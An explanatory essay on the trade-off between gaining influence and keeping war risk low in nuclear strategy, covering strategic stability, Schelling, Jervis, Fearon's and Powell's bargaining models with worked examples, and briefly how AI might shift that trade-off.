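# War Risk, Influence and Reassurance: The Trade-off Between Changing the Status Quo and Keeping It Stable, and How AI May Alter It

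## The choice between influence and stability

Competing states want influence, the ability to get other states to accept outcomes they would not otherwise choose, but they also want to avoid war. Military pressure can increase a state's influence, but it can also make war more likely. If a state avoids that risk, others may begin to ignore its wishes. International relations scholars studied this problem through most of the Cold War, mainly in relation to nuclear weapons, and some now ask whether artificial intelligence makes the choice harder or easier.

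### A decision about missiles

In the 1970s the Soviet Union aimed a new medium-range missile, the SS-20, at Western Europe. NATO had to decide whether to respond by stationing new American missiles there, including the Pershing II.

Stationing the missiles in Western Europe gives NATO more influence, because Soviet threats against West Germany are less effective when NATO can respond from nearby. It may also raise war risk, the probability that a course of action ends in war whether or not anyone intends it. Fast, accurate missiles leave Soviet commanders little time in a crisis, and a commander who expects to lose his forces in the first minutes has a reason to fire them early. Soviet leaders become less confident that NATO will leave them alone, while West German leaders become more confident that the United States will defend them. Keeping the missiles in the United States reverses most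 of these effects and adds to the fear, which NATO governments called decoupling, that an American president would not risk American cities to defend European ones.

Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, draws on the historian Susan Colbourn to note that American negotiators had suggested in arms talks that mobile missiles were good for stability because they were hard to destroy. The SS-20 and the Pershing II both had the qualities that many experts had praised, but their deployment still brought on the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War.

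Most of the subject's terms apply to this decision. Deterrence means using threats to prevent an act, here a Soviet attack. Compellence, Schelling's word, means using threats to force one, such as the removal of the SS-20s. Extended deterrence is a promise to defend an ally, including with nuclear weapons. Reassurance can mean convincing a rival that a state will not attack or exploit it, or convincing an ally that the state will not abandon it. The Pershing II could reassure allies but make it harder to reassure the Soviet Union.

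A threat also needs to come with a promise that the target will not be punished if it complies, which is called coercive assurance. If Moscow expects the American missiles to arrive whatever it does with its own, it gains nothing by giving way. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues more generally in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that a threat has to be contingent, so that the harm follows if, and only if, the other side does the forbidden thing.

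A status quo state is content with the present distribution of territory, rights and power, and a revisionist state wants to change it. One government can be both, as the Soviet Union was around 1960, when it wanted a new status for West Berlin but no change in Eastern Europe.

Risk acceptance, loosely, is willingness to accept a given probability of war for a given gain. In the strict sense, it means preferring a gamble to getting the gamble's average value for certain. For example, a government that values every acre of a disputed province equally is risk-acceptant in the strict sense if it prefers a coin toss for the whole province to a guaranteed half. A government that accepts a ten percent chance of war for a very large prize may not be risk-acceptant in this sense, because it may simply have calculated that the expected gain outweighs the expected cost.

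### What strategic stability means

People who use the term "strategic stability" have never agreed on what it means. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports three senses set out by Edward Warner, who represented the US secretary of defense at the New START arms talks. In the narrowest sense, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms race stability). A broader sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The broadest is a region or world in which states get on peacefully.

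Washington mostly uses the first definition. Russian officials have moved between the first and the second, and many Chinese writers doubt that the classic concept applies to a relationship as unequal as the one with the United States. The definition is still disputed. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), on differing national interpretations, starts from the narrow definition, while Dmitri Trenin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, wanted one that covers ways to prevent any military confrontation between nuclear states.

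The narrow sense rests on what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Two states may both prefer peace, yet if each can destroy the other's weapons before they are launched, each has to worry that the other will strike first. According to Jervis, the danger depends on how much a state gains by striking first instead of second and how likely it thinks war is.

Suppose a leader expects a loss of 60 from a war he starts, 100 from a war the rival starts, and zero from peace. Striking brings a certain loss of 60, while waiting brings an expected loss of 100 times the probability that the rival is about to strike. A leader who only wants to minimize his losses will therefore attack once that probability exceeds 60 percent. Jervis notes that early writers left out what a state expects from a lasting peace. If the state is unhappy with the status quo and peace carries a loss of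 20, the threshold drops to 50 percent. If the rival also has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, starting the war brings a loss of 100 as well. Striking first then can't reduce the leader's expected loss, however likely he thinks a rival attack is.

Acton proposes an even narrower definition, in which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. That concern can lead a state to fire within minutes, disperse its forces within days, move missiles over months, or build up its arsenal over years. In October 1969, the Chinese defense minister Lin Biao ordered a nuclear alert because he expected a Soviet strike. Khrushchev learned early in 1962 that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the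 summer before, and this seems to have been part of why he sent missiles to Cuba.

Critics such as Albert Wohlstetter and David Yost objected that wars have political causes and that the theory puts too much weight on the characteristics of weapons. Acton agrees that politics is the main cause, but replies that fear of a first strike is one of several possible causes of nuclear use, and that it needs a separate term because removing one cause may create another.

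His example is the Cold War dispute over damage limitation, the ability to destroy enough Soviet weapons to come out of a nuclear war relatively unscathed. Its supporters accepted what they thought was a small rise in the chance that Moscow would strike first out of fear. In return, they expected a larger fall in the chance that the Soviets would invade Western Europe and force the United States to use nuclear weapons. Whether or not they were right about these risks, a definition of strategic stability that covers every motive for first use obscures the trade-off. That is a good reason to use "strategic stability", when unqualified, only in the narrow sense, and to treat a low chance of major war as a separate and looser idea.

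### Two claims that both say "must"

The missile decision suggests two claims: a state seeking to change the status quo must accept more war risk, and a state seeking stability must cede influence to reassure others. Either claim could be true without the other.

Both claims use the word "must", so a single counterexample would refute either one. The first would be false if any state changed the status quo at no added risk, and the second would be false if any state calmed its rivals while keeping all its influence. With "usually" instead, both claims would be easy to believe and hard to refute. The evidence therefore has to show that the trade-off is unavoidable, not just common, and a long list of cases in which pressure turned out to be dangerous would not be enough.

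Another difficulty with the claim about reassurance is that a state's allies and rivals may want opposite things from it. Gavin gives the example of West Germany, which Washington wanted to stay in NATO and do without nuclear weapons. For that, West German leaders had to believe that an American president would use nuclear weapons in their defense, and use them on Warsaw Pact territory instead of German soil. This required a strategy of striking early and aiming at enemy forces, which is about the least reassuring posture a state can show a rival. But if Washington had accepted mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can devastate the other whoever strikes first, Bonn might have sought its own bomb, a prospect that alarmed Moscow more than almost anything. Reassuring an ally in this case reduced the rival's confidence, and it is hard to see what influence Washington gave up,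 so the claim may hold for reassuring rivals but not allies.

### Schelling on both sides

Most of the field treats the American economist Thomas Schelling as the founder of strategic stability theory, but he also wrote the standard account of how to use the risk of war to gain influence. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Morton Halperin argued that the worst feature of the weapons of their day was the advantage they might give to whoever started a war. Both superpowers would benefit from removing that advantage, so each had an interest in the other feeling safe.

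Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that no one believes a threat to commit suicide, but a state can believably take a step that might get out of hand. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" and used the idea in a memorandum for President Kennedy on the Berlin crisis. Brinkmanship is the general practice of deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first.

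Jervis noticed the conflict early. He observed that when Schelling writes on arms control, he treats unintended war as the danger and reassurance as the remedy, but when he writes on deterrence, he treats looking weak as the danger and a show of resolve as the remedy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Gavin quotes, found the same "basic tension" in all the leading strategists of the period, who were drawn to both approaches, often at the same time.

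Gavin judges Schelling more harshly, arguing that he set out to exploit the same risks of accident and miscalculation that he elsewhere wanted to remove. Gavin attributes this to American aims, since a United States that only had to protect itself could have settled for mutual vulnerability. Schelling's ideas about restraint helped prepare the 1972 treaties limiting missile defenses and strategic arms, while his ideas about coercion inspired the graduated bombing of North Vietnam, which its planners meant as a signal.

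Gavin separates the books a little too sharply. As Acton points out, the first long treatment of crisis stability is in *The Strategy of Conflict*, so the two ideas appeared in the same book from the start. Jervis also thinks the contradiction arises more in practice than in theory, because a state can in principle promise not to attack and threaten to retaliate at the same time.

Jervis also answers those who thought stability was too dangerous for the United States. They worried about what Glenn Snyder called the stability-instability paradox. If neither side can gain from all-out nuclear war, neither can credibly threaten it over anything less than an all-out attack, so smaller aggression becomes safer. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that Washington could not accept a crisis stability that ruled out its own first use. Jervis replies that limited violence can escalate. A limited response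 therefore carries some chance of catastrophe, and that chance protects allies even when neither side's forces are vulnerable. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane against Moscow's wishes, and Kennedy decided that the confrontation had become too dangerous to continue.

This argument is persuasive, but it preserves influence by leaving some risk of war in place. Jervis accepted this when he wrote elsewhere that "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence", though he doubted that arms control could ever produce that much stability. If he is right, the pressure a nuclear state can exert comes partly from the remaining danger of war, which is the first claim in its simplest form.

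### Measures that serve both aims

In 1958 Wohlstetter's RAND paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, questioned whether the nuclear balance was as stable as most people supposed. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, Schelling recalls that such worries led the Air Force to keep some bombers always in the air. They also led the government to replace the Atlas and Titan missiles, whose fueling could take longer than a Soviet missile's flight, with the quick-launching Minuteman in hardened silos and the Polaris missile on submarines.

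These steps both improved the American position and lowered the risk of war. A country that can always retaliate is harder to bully, and it has no need to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. The Soviet Union lost nothing either because, as Acton notes, submarine missiles were too inaccurate to threaten its strategic forces until the last years of the Cold War. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable systems too. When some asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, he answered that Moscow would think of attacking only if it believed itself vulnerable. Acton judges that these unilateral purchases did more for crisis stability than anything else in the period.

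So a state has to choose between more influence and less war risk only once such measures run out, at what an economist would call the frontier. Until then, it can have both. The effect of a measure can also change over time, as it did with submarines: Gavin counts the later Trident D-5 missile among the systems whose accuracy and other qualities arguably worked against stability. Even the early steps may have had drawbacks for some countries. Some analysts feared that a secure Soviet force would deter the United States from answering an attack on Western Europe with nuclear weapons. Schelling says the issue seemed to disappear after the Cuban crisis, but Gavin's account of West Germany suggests that it never did for allies.

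New technology can move the frontier either way. *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which opens a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, describes how AI, cheap sensors and precise conventional missiles might together expose mobile launchers and submarines that were once safe. It also acknowledges that machine analysis could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise. A government afraid of losing contact with its forces may resort to delegation, giving a machine or a subordinate the authority to act without a further decision by the leader. Delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. Much of the newer debate concerns advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Writers often use other terms for it, such as AGI or superintelligence.

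### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models of bargaining and costly signals can test whether a state must accept more risk of war to gain influence. If a state can gain influence without added risk in a consistent model, the trade-off is not logically necessary, though the model cannot show how often real conditions resemble its assumptions.

Historical records show what leaders feared and what trade-offs they thought they were making. But the records are easy to misread, and a case supports a claim only to the extent that it has been interpreted correctly. Gavin complains that the early strategists saw Pearl Harbor as a completely unexpected attack, when American demands on Japan had made war very likely for months. He also complains that they saw the outbreak of war in 1914 as an accident caused by mobilization timetables, a view most historians now reject.

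Statistics on many disputes can show what usually happens. But governments choose when to threaten, and presumably do so more often when they think war is unlikely, so a low rate of war after threats does not necessarily mean that threats are safe. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning threats and promises at random, but the people they survey will never have to carry out a threat or promise.

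Crisis games can replay situations that have occurred only a handful of times in history. But nobody can die in a game, and players may be bolder because they know this. When the player is a language model, it is also unclear whether its choices resemble those of leaders at all. The roundtable's *Introduction* raises a related problem for AI advisers: real nuclear crises are so rare that developers may have to train these systems on simulations and wargames, and errors in the games could then appear in the advice.

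## Bargaining models of pressure and war risk

### Why two states should be able to settle

Suppose a government wants part of a neighbor's territory. It can demand a little or a lot, and the neighbor can give way or fight. Researchers use formal bargaining models to work out how large a demand would serve the government best and how much risk of war it would carry. Fearon (1995) built a simple model of this kind in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and later writers still draw on it.

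Fearon asks why wars happen when fighting is wasteful and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that the war would have produced. In his example, two players must split $100. If they fail to agree, each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

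More generally, let the prize be worth 1 and let the challenger win a war with probability p. War costs the challenger c and the rival k, in the same units as the prize. The challenger prefers a settlement to war if its share is above p − c, and the rival prefers one if the challenger's share is below p + k. Fearon calls the space between these limits the bargaining range. Its width is c + k, so a more destructive war leaves more settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

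The result needs a few assumptions. One is that neither side is risk-acceptant in the strict sense. Fearon compares a risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler and thinks few leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. Another is that the sides can divide the prize. When France and Prussia quarreled over who should take the Spanish throne, for example, nobody proposed that the two candidates alternate. But states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another, and Fearon suspects that when they can't compromise, the reason is more often custom and domestic politics than the prize itself. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. Two states could toss a coin for the throne and avoid the destruction of war, so the difficulty is that the loser might fight anyway.

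### How much to demand

Fearon's main explanation for why states go to war even when there is a deal both would prefer is that each side knows things about itself that the other does not. In his model, the challenger takes a share of the prize, and the rival then either accepts this or goes to war. If the challenger knew exactly how much war would hurt its rival, it would take the most the rival would accept, and there would be no war. When it has to guess, it faces a trade-off: "The larger the grab, the greater the risk of war".

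Suppose the challenger wins a war with probability 0.5 at a cost of 0.2, so war is worth 0.3 to it. Only the rival knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. A rival with cost k gets 0.5 − k from war and 1 − x from accepting a demand of x, so it fights whenever k is less than x − 0.5.

Demanding 0.50 is safe, because even a rival with no war costs would gain nothing by fighting. If the demand is 0.60, the quarter of possible rivals with war costs below 0.10 fight.

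| Challenger's demand | Chance of war | Challenger's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.519 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.525 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.519 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.300 |

If the challenger demands 0.50 + d, the chance of war is d divided by 0.4, or 2.5d. The challenger gets 0.3 from war and 0.50 + d otherwise, so its average payoff is 2.5d × 0.3 + (1 − 2.5d)(0.50 + d). This simplifies to 0.50 + 0.5d − 2.5d², which is largest when d is 0.10. The challenger's best demand is therefore 0.60, with a 25 percent chance of war.

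By asking for more, the challenger gets a slightly better deal from most rivals but ends up at war with a few more of them. At 0.50, asking for a little more is worth it because nearly every rival will accept and the loss from a war is modest. At 0.60, a quarter of rivals are already fighting, and the challenger loses 0.30 from each additional war, the difference between a share of 0.60 and a war worth 0.30. The gain from asking for more then exactly equals the loss.

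This challenger is neither reckless nor risk-acceptant, since it only wants the best average result. A more cautious challenger would ask for less. If it valued shares by their square root, so that half the prize was worth about 0.71 of the whole, it would demand 0.50 and run no risk. If it valued them by their square, so that half the prize was worth only 0.25 of the whole, it would be risk-acceptant in the strict sense. It would then demand about 0.74, with a 59 percent chance of war. (Both calculations keep the value of war at 0.3.)

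The challenger's best demand also depends on its own cost of war. If war cost it nothing, it would demand 0.70 and accept a 50 percent chance of war, but with a cost of 0.4 or more it would make the safe demand. Fearon proves more generally that, for a wide range of assumptions about the rival's costs, the challenger's best demand always carries some risk of war if its own costs are small enough.

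Not knowing the rival's cost of war hurts the challenger most. If the challenger could learn that cost before choosing, it would take 0.70 on average and never fight, compared with an average payoff of 0.525 when it has to guess. Better information can therefore give the challenger more influence while making war less likely. Arguments about AI can be read as claims about which of these numbers it would change.

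### Why the rival can't just tell the truth

Asking a rival what a war would cost it doesn't help the challenger, because every rival would say "nothing" to get the smallest demand. Fearon shows that if the rival can say anything without penalty, the challenger makes the same demand whatever the rival announces, as long as the challenger doesn't choose its demand at random. The risk of war is then the same as if the rival had said nothing.

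His example is July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was true, but Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it had been bluffing.

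A signal of resolve is believable only if a less determined state would be unwilling to send it. Governments signal resolve by building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, sending forces abroad, or staking their reputation with voters on standing firm. Several of these steps make war harder to avoid. A state that wants to prove it would fight may therefore have to risk war, even if the leaders on both sides are rational and know what they would lose by fighting.

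Some secrets are also too valuable to reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region. Revealing its plans might have persuaded the Tsar to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but would have made those plans less likely to work.

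Fearon was cautious about claiming that secrets about military strength often lead to war. If they did, a leader who met an unexpectedly tough negotiating position would sometimes conclude that the other side was stronger than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis. Leaders do very often change their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight, the kind of uncertainty in the worked example.

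The model also can't predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a given dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the worked example, if some sign showed which rivals would fight, the challenger could see it too and would ask those rivals for less, so the remaining wars would be ones that no one could have predicted.

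### Running a risk instead of choosing a war

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war gets the prize. An all-out war between two states with second-strike capability has no winner, so such states press each other with what Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state that can bear the shared risk of war longer gets its way.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would run in order to prevail. Suppose winning is worth 1, conceding 0, and a nuclear strike −9. If the state runs a risk r of a strike and otherwise wins, its expected payoff is (1 − r) × 1 + r × (−9) = 1 − 10r. This is better than conceding as long as r is below 10 percent, so the state's resolve is 10 percent.

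If winning is worth 2, the sum becomes 2 − 11r and the limit rises to 2/11, about 18 percent. The limit also rises if conceding is itself painful. With winning worth 1 again but conceding worth −1, it is 20 percent. Two countries with equally destructive arsenals can therefore have very different resolve, so one's threat doesn't simply offset the other's.

Powell finds that there is no crisis when both sides know whose resolve is greater. A state that will accept at most a 10 percent risk of war knows that it will eventually have to back down against one that will accept 18 percent, so it backs down at the start. The more resolute state gets its way at no risk. A crisis can occur only when the states are unsure whose limit is higher, so that each can hope the other will give up first.

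None of this requires leaders who enjoy danger. Powell thinks critics of the theory have often missed this, and he quotes Trachtenberg's finding that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis accepted "a certain risk of nuclear war". Those officials could accept that risk and still be very reluctant to go further.

In 2003, Powell analyzed missile defense, which shows how protection can increase both a state's influence and the danger it faces. Suppose a defensive system reduced the expected loss in a disaster from 9 to 4. The highest risk of disaster the state would accept would double from 10 to 20 percent, so it could press its rivals harder. Powell concludes that American defenses would make a hostile new nuclear state somewhat more likely to back down. But unless they were extremely effective, they would also raise the chance of nuclear weapons hitting the United States. Even a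 government that judged its defenses correctly would choose to run more risk.

The theory explains less about where the chance comes from. Accidents and false warnings account for some of it, but often a person still has to decide whether to escalate. Pauly and McDermott (2023) therefore look at how people differ in their tolerance of risk, emotional self-control and resilience. If they are right, a state's resolve depends partly on who makes its decisions, and a rival may find that resolve hard to estimate in advance.

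### More force, more danger

In standard accounts of brinkmanship, having the stronger army makes almost no difference. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, objects that leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. In his model, the challenger decides how much military power to bring to bear. More power makes the challenger more likely to prevail in the fighting, but also makes the fighting more likely to escalate to a nuclear exchange. The defender can manipulate the nuclear risk directly.

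A simplified calculation that leaves out the defender's choices illustrates the trade-off. Winning, losing and disaster are again worth 1, 0 and −9. A large attack has a 4 percent risk of disaster and, if it avoids disaster, an 80 percent chance of success. For a small attack, the figures are 1 percent and 40 percent. The large attack has an expected value of about 0.41 and the small one about 0.31, so the challenger chooses the large attack.

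If both risks double, the large attack is worth only about 0.02 and the small one about 0.21, so the challenger switches to the small one. The risk the challenger runs falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, even though each option has become twice as dangerous.

Powell's main result is that the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less military power the challenger uses. A challenger that expects its rival to hold out has less to gain from a bigger attack. So even a state that wants to change the status quo can limit its war risk by limiting its force, though this also makes it less likely to win.

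States can try to improve the trade-off between pressure and war risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) develops a "conventional options theory" of threatening nuclear-armed rivals with limited conventional attacks. One condition for such a threat to succeed is that the challenger has an option that can achieve its military goal without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. A state with such an option can exert more pressure at the same risk.

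### When a larger force is safer

Powell assumes that adding conventional forces to a conflict always adds nuclear risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, instead ties that risk to how long the fighting lasts. Evenly matched armies tend to fight longer, which leaves more time for a faulty warning, a unit that misreads its map, or an attack on a command system that also controls nuclear weapons. Adding forces therefore increases nuclear risk if it brings the two sides closer to equality, and reduces it if it makes the war one-sided.

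In Schram's game, the defender first pays for a level of conventional force, which determines its probability p of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. If they fight, a nuclear exchange can occur at a constant rate n, while the war ends conventionally at the rate α/[p(1 − p)], where α sets how fast such wars end. The conventional rate is lowest when the sides are equal. With n at 0.1 and α at 0.25, an even war has about a 9 percent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with about 3.5 percent when the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning a conventional war.

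To deter the challenger, the defender has to be strong enough that the challenger would be worse off fighting and that the defender would be willing to fight. Nuclear risk makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. It makes war worse for the challenger, so the defender needs less force to discourage it. But it also makes war worse for the defender, who then needs better odds before it will fight.

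Suppose both sides value the territory at v, and each loses c per unit of time from fighting and N from a nuclear exchange. Schram's formulas then imply that the challenger stays away once the defender's chance of winning reaches αv/(c + nN), and that the defender is willing to fight once its chance reaches 1 − αv/(c + nN). The defender's chance has to reach the higher of these two thresholds.

With α = 0.1, c = 1 and N = 100, a defender of territory worth 8 needs an 80 percent chance of winning to deter a challenger if there is no nuclear risk. A nuclear rate of 0.0025 lowers this to 64 percent. If the territory is worth only 3, the same nuclear risk raises the requirement from 70 to 76 percent. Nuclear risk makes deterrence easier when both sides care a great deal about the territory, as Schram thinks they did about West Germany, and harder when neither cares much. In the second case, a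 challenger may be able to take the territory without a fight because the defender won't risk nuclear war over it.

In the model, more nuclear risk leads to fewer wars overall. But when the defender expects to fight, it may use either more or less force than it otherwise would, to keep the war short. Schram uses this to explain why Soviet leaders sent 30,000 troops into Hungary in November 1956, when a Western intervention was possible. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans might not have had time to respond. Schram also cites India, which sent at least 40,000 more soldiers and police to Jammu and Kashmir in 2019, when it ended the region's autonomy.

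The cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. As Schram acknowledges, a government has many reasons to end a revolution quickly, and India's internal deliberations are still secret. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a faster war is safer. A very large attack might frighten a nuclear-armed rival into acting sooner, a possibility Schram leaves to future research. He lets only the defender build up its forces, and notes that letting the challenger do so too would sometimes undermine his results. The model also excludes threats to a state's existence and cases like the Cuban missile crisis, where the nuclear risk arose without a war.

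Schram and Powell disagree about whether a state can prove its resolve peacefully. In Powell's 2015 model, raising the nuclear risk harms the defender only if war breaks out, so a less resolute defender can easily imitate a resolute one. The resolute defender can prove its resolve only by sometimes fighting. In Schram's model, a resolute defender can buy more conventional force than a bluffer would be willing to pay for, and the challenger stays away. A state can then prove its resolve by spending money instead of risking war, at least when it is defending what it has.

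### Two readings of the stability-instability paradox

On the usual reading of the stability-instability paradox, which worried Jervis's opponents, a safer nuclear balance makes small wars more common.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, describes how NATO planners talked of "coupling" a conventional war in Europe to a global nuclear war and avoided the word "destabilize". But they were deliberately giving up some stability, because they wanted the Soviet Union to believe that a small war might escalate.

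Powell's 2015 article supports a different reading. He treats a less stable nuclear balance as one with a sharper trade-off between power and risk. A sharper trade-off makes intense fighting less likely and low-level fighting more likely, for the same reason that the challenger in the calculation above switched to a small attack when the risks doubled. On this reading, small wars happen because the nuclear balance is dangerous, and a safer balance would lead to fewer small wars but more large ones.

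The two readings therefore disagree about what a safer nuclear balance would do to small wars. The 1999 war between India and Pakistan at Kargil, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, could fit either one. Pakistan may have acted because it ruled out nuclear war, or India may have limited its response because it thought nuclear war was a real risk. Trager writes that Kapur and Ganguly debated whether the tests prompted such conflicts or the conflicts happened despite them. This one case can't settle the question. Schram adds that both sides may show no restraint in places where a massive deployment can end a crisis quickly.

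### Does change have to be riskier?

The worked example includes an exception to the claim that a state must accept more war risk to change the status quo. A challenger that holds 0.40 of the prize, less than its military strength would win for it, can safely raise its share to 0.50 because no rival would gain by fighting over the change. It risks war only if it asks for more than 0.50. It could safely go further if it knew its rival's costs of fighting, or if both sides knew whose resolve was greater.

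The strict version of the claim is false in theory, but the models support a narrower one. When a state is unsure how much its rival will tolerate, and already has about as much as it could expect to win by fighting, each further demand adds to the risk of war.

States that only want to keep what they have also risk war, because in Fearon's model the rival can go to war even if the other state does nothing. In the worked example, a state that already holds 0.60 and asks for nothing more faces the same 25 percent chance of war as a state that has just reached 0.60 by seizing another 0.10. The risk depends on the gap between a state's share and what it could win by fighting, regardless of how it got that share.

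Brinkmanship is just as symmetrical. Powell (2003) applies it both to interests a state wants to acquire and to those it wants to protect. A defender for whom keeping a territory is worth 0, losing it −1 and disaster −9 will run a risk of disaster of up to 1/9, about 11 percent. A challenger who would gain 1 by taking the territory, and for whom disaster is also −9, will run a risk of up to 10 percent. Experiments have to show whether people also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A status quo state that wants to deter a rival is therefore also accepting war risk for influence, since it wants the rival not to take something the rival would like to have.

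### Wars that nobody's demand has caused

War can also break out when both sides know everything about each other. In what Fearon calls a commitment problem, both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one would have an incentive to break it later, and no higher authority can make it keep its word.

Preventive war is his main example. Suppose a declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 percent chance from next year on. Holding the whole prize is worth 1 a year, and each later year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before, so holding it forever is worth 10. Fighting a war lowers the declining state's payoff by 2.

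If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2, which is 5. If it waits, the rising state can offer it the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state will leave it only 0.1 a year, because a war would then be worth no more than that to the declining state. Those later shares are worth 0.9 today, so waiting is worth 1.9 and the declining state attacks.

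A promise to leave the declining state 0.7 every year would be worth 7 to the declining state. The rising state would get 3 from that arrangement, compared with 1 from fighting now if war also costs it 2. Both would gain, but the rising state can't bind itself to keep the promise once it is strong enough to break it.

The declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later. It need not fear an attack, and it isn't trying to win anything new. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait partly in this way, because a stronger Iraq could have used its control of oil to pressure the United States without attacking it. He also thinks German fears of growing Russian power made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though they still seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. The rising state in the model does want more, since it will use its strength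 when it has it. War comes because both states expect this change in the status quo, even though the rising state has not yet demanded it.

A first-strike advantage can cause war even between less ambitious states. Suppose each of two equal states wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, and war costs each of them 0.2 of the prize. Each then needs at least 0.55 of the prize to accept peace. Together they need 1.10, which is more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced a case this extreme, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that smaller first-strike advantages leave fewer workable settlements, which makes uncertainty and other problems more dangerous.

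Territory can create a similar problem if whoever holds it becomes stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they could not trust him to stop there once the islands had strengthened his position. The two sides then fought a costly war that, in Fearon's view, both clearly wanted to avoid. Finland, a status quo state, took on a large war risk by refusing to concede the islands, although the crisis began with a Soviet demand.

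In all these cases, a state that wants change should compare the risk of pressing its rivals with the risk of leaving things as they are, since the second risk may not be small either. A rising state may be safer if it gives up some of its new strength before its rival decides to attack. Fearon sees an example in the older European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory was expected to let the others make gains too.

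## Models of reassurance and its price

### Why defensive measures frighten others

A rising state that offers its neighbors compensation still has to convince them that it won't seek further gains. They can't observe its intentions or infer them from the size of its fleet, because the same ships may serve for attack or defense. Scholars call this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

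*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon.

Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag by working together, but any one of them can ruin the hunt by chasing a rabbit. Suppose two states would both like to disarm together, which is worth 4 to each. Staying armed while the other disarms is worth 3, an arms race is worth 2, and disarming alone is worth 0. If a state thinks the other will disarm with probability q, disarming is worth 4q on average and staying armed is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. It will disarm only if q is above two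 thirds. Two states that both prefer to disarm together will therefore stay armed if each is only 60 percent sure that the other will disarm.

If disarming alone were worth 1 instead of 0, a confidence of one half would be enough. Jervis thinks the fear of disarming alone drives the security dilemma more than anything else, so states that are hard to conquer can risk trusting others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most small wars and revolutions on the Continent, because it would have time to respond if one became dangerous. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not protect itself without threatening other states. It feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs.

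Governments sometimes fail even to consider mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Jervis points out that it omitted the possibility that neither would build one.

### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

When a rival arms, a government has to judge whether the rival is afraid or ambitious. Jervis described a model of conflict for each case. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid and threats confirm its fears. It arms further or hardens its position, and the first state concludes that it should have made stronger threats. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious. It takes concessions as a sign of weakness and demands more, and it may ignore a final warning even when the other side means it.

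The two models lead to opposite advice, but Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that people who disagree about which one to apply mostly disagree about the rival's intentions. In the 1980s, two people who accepted both models could still have disagreed about policy, with one recommending conciliation because they thought Moscow was frightened and the other recommending firmness because they thought it was ambitious.

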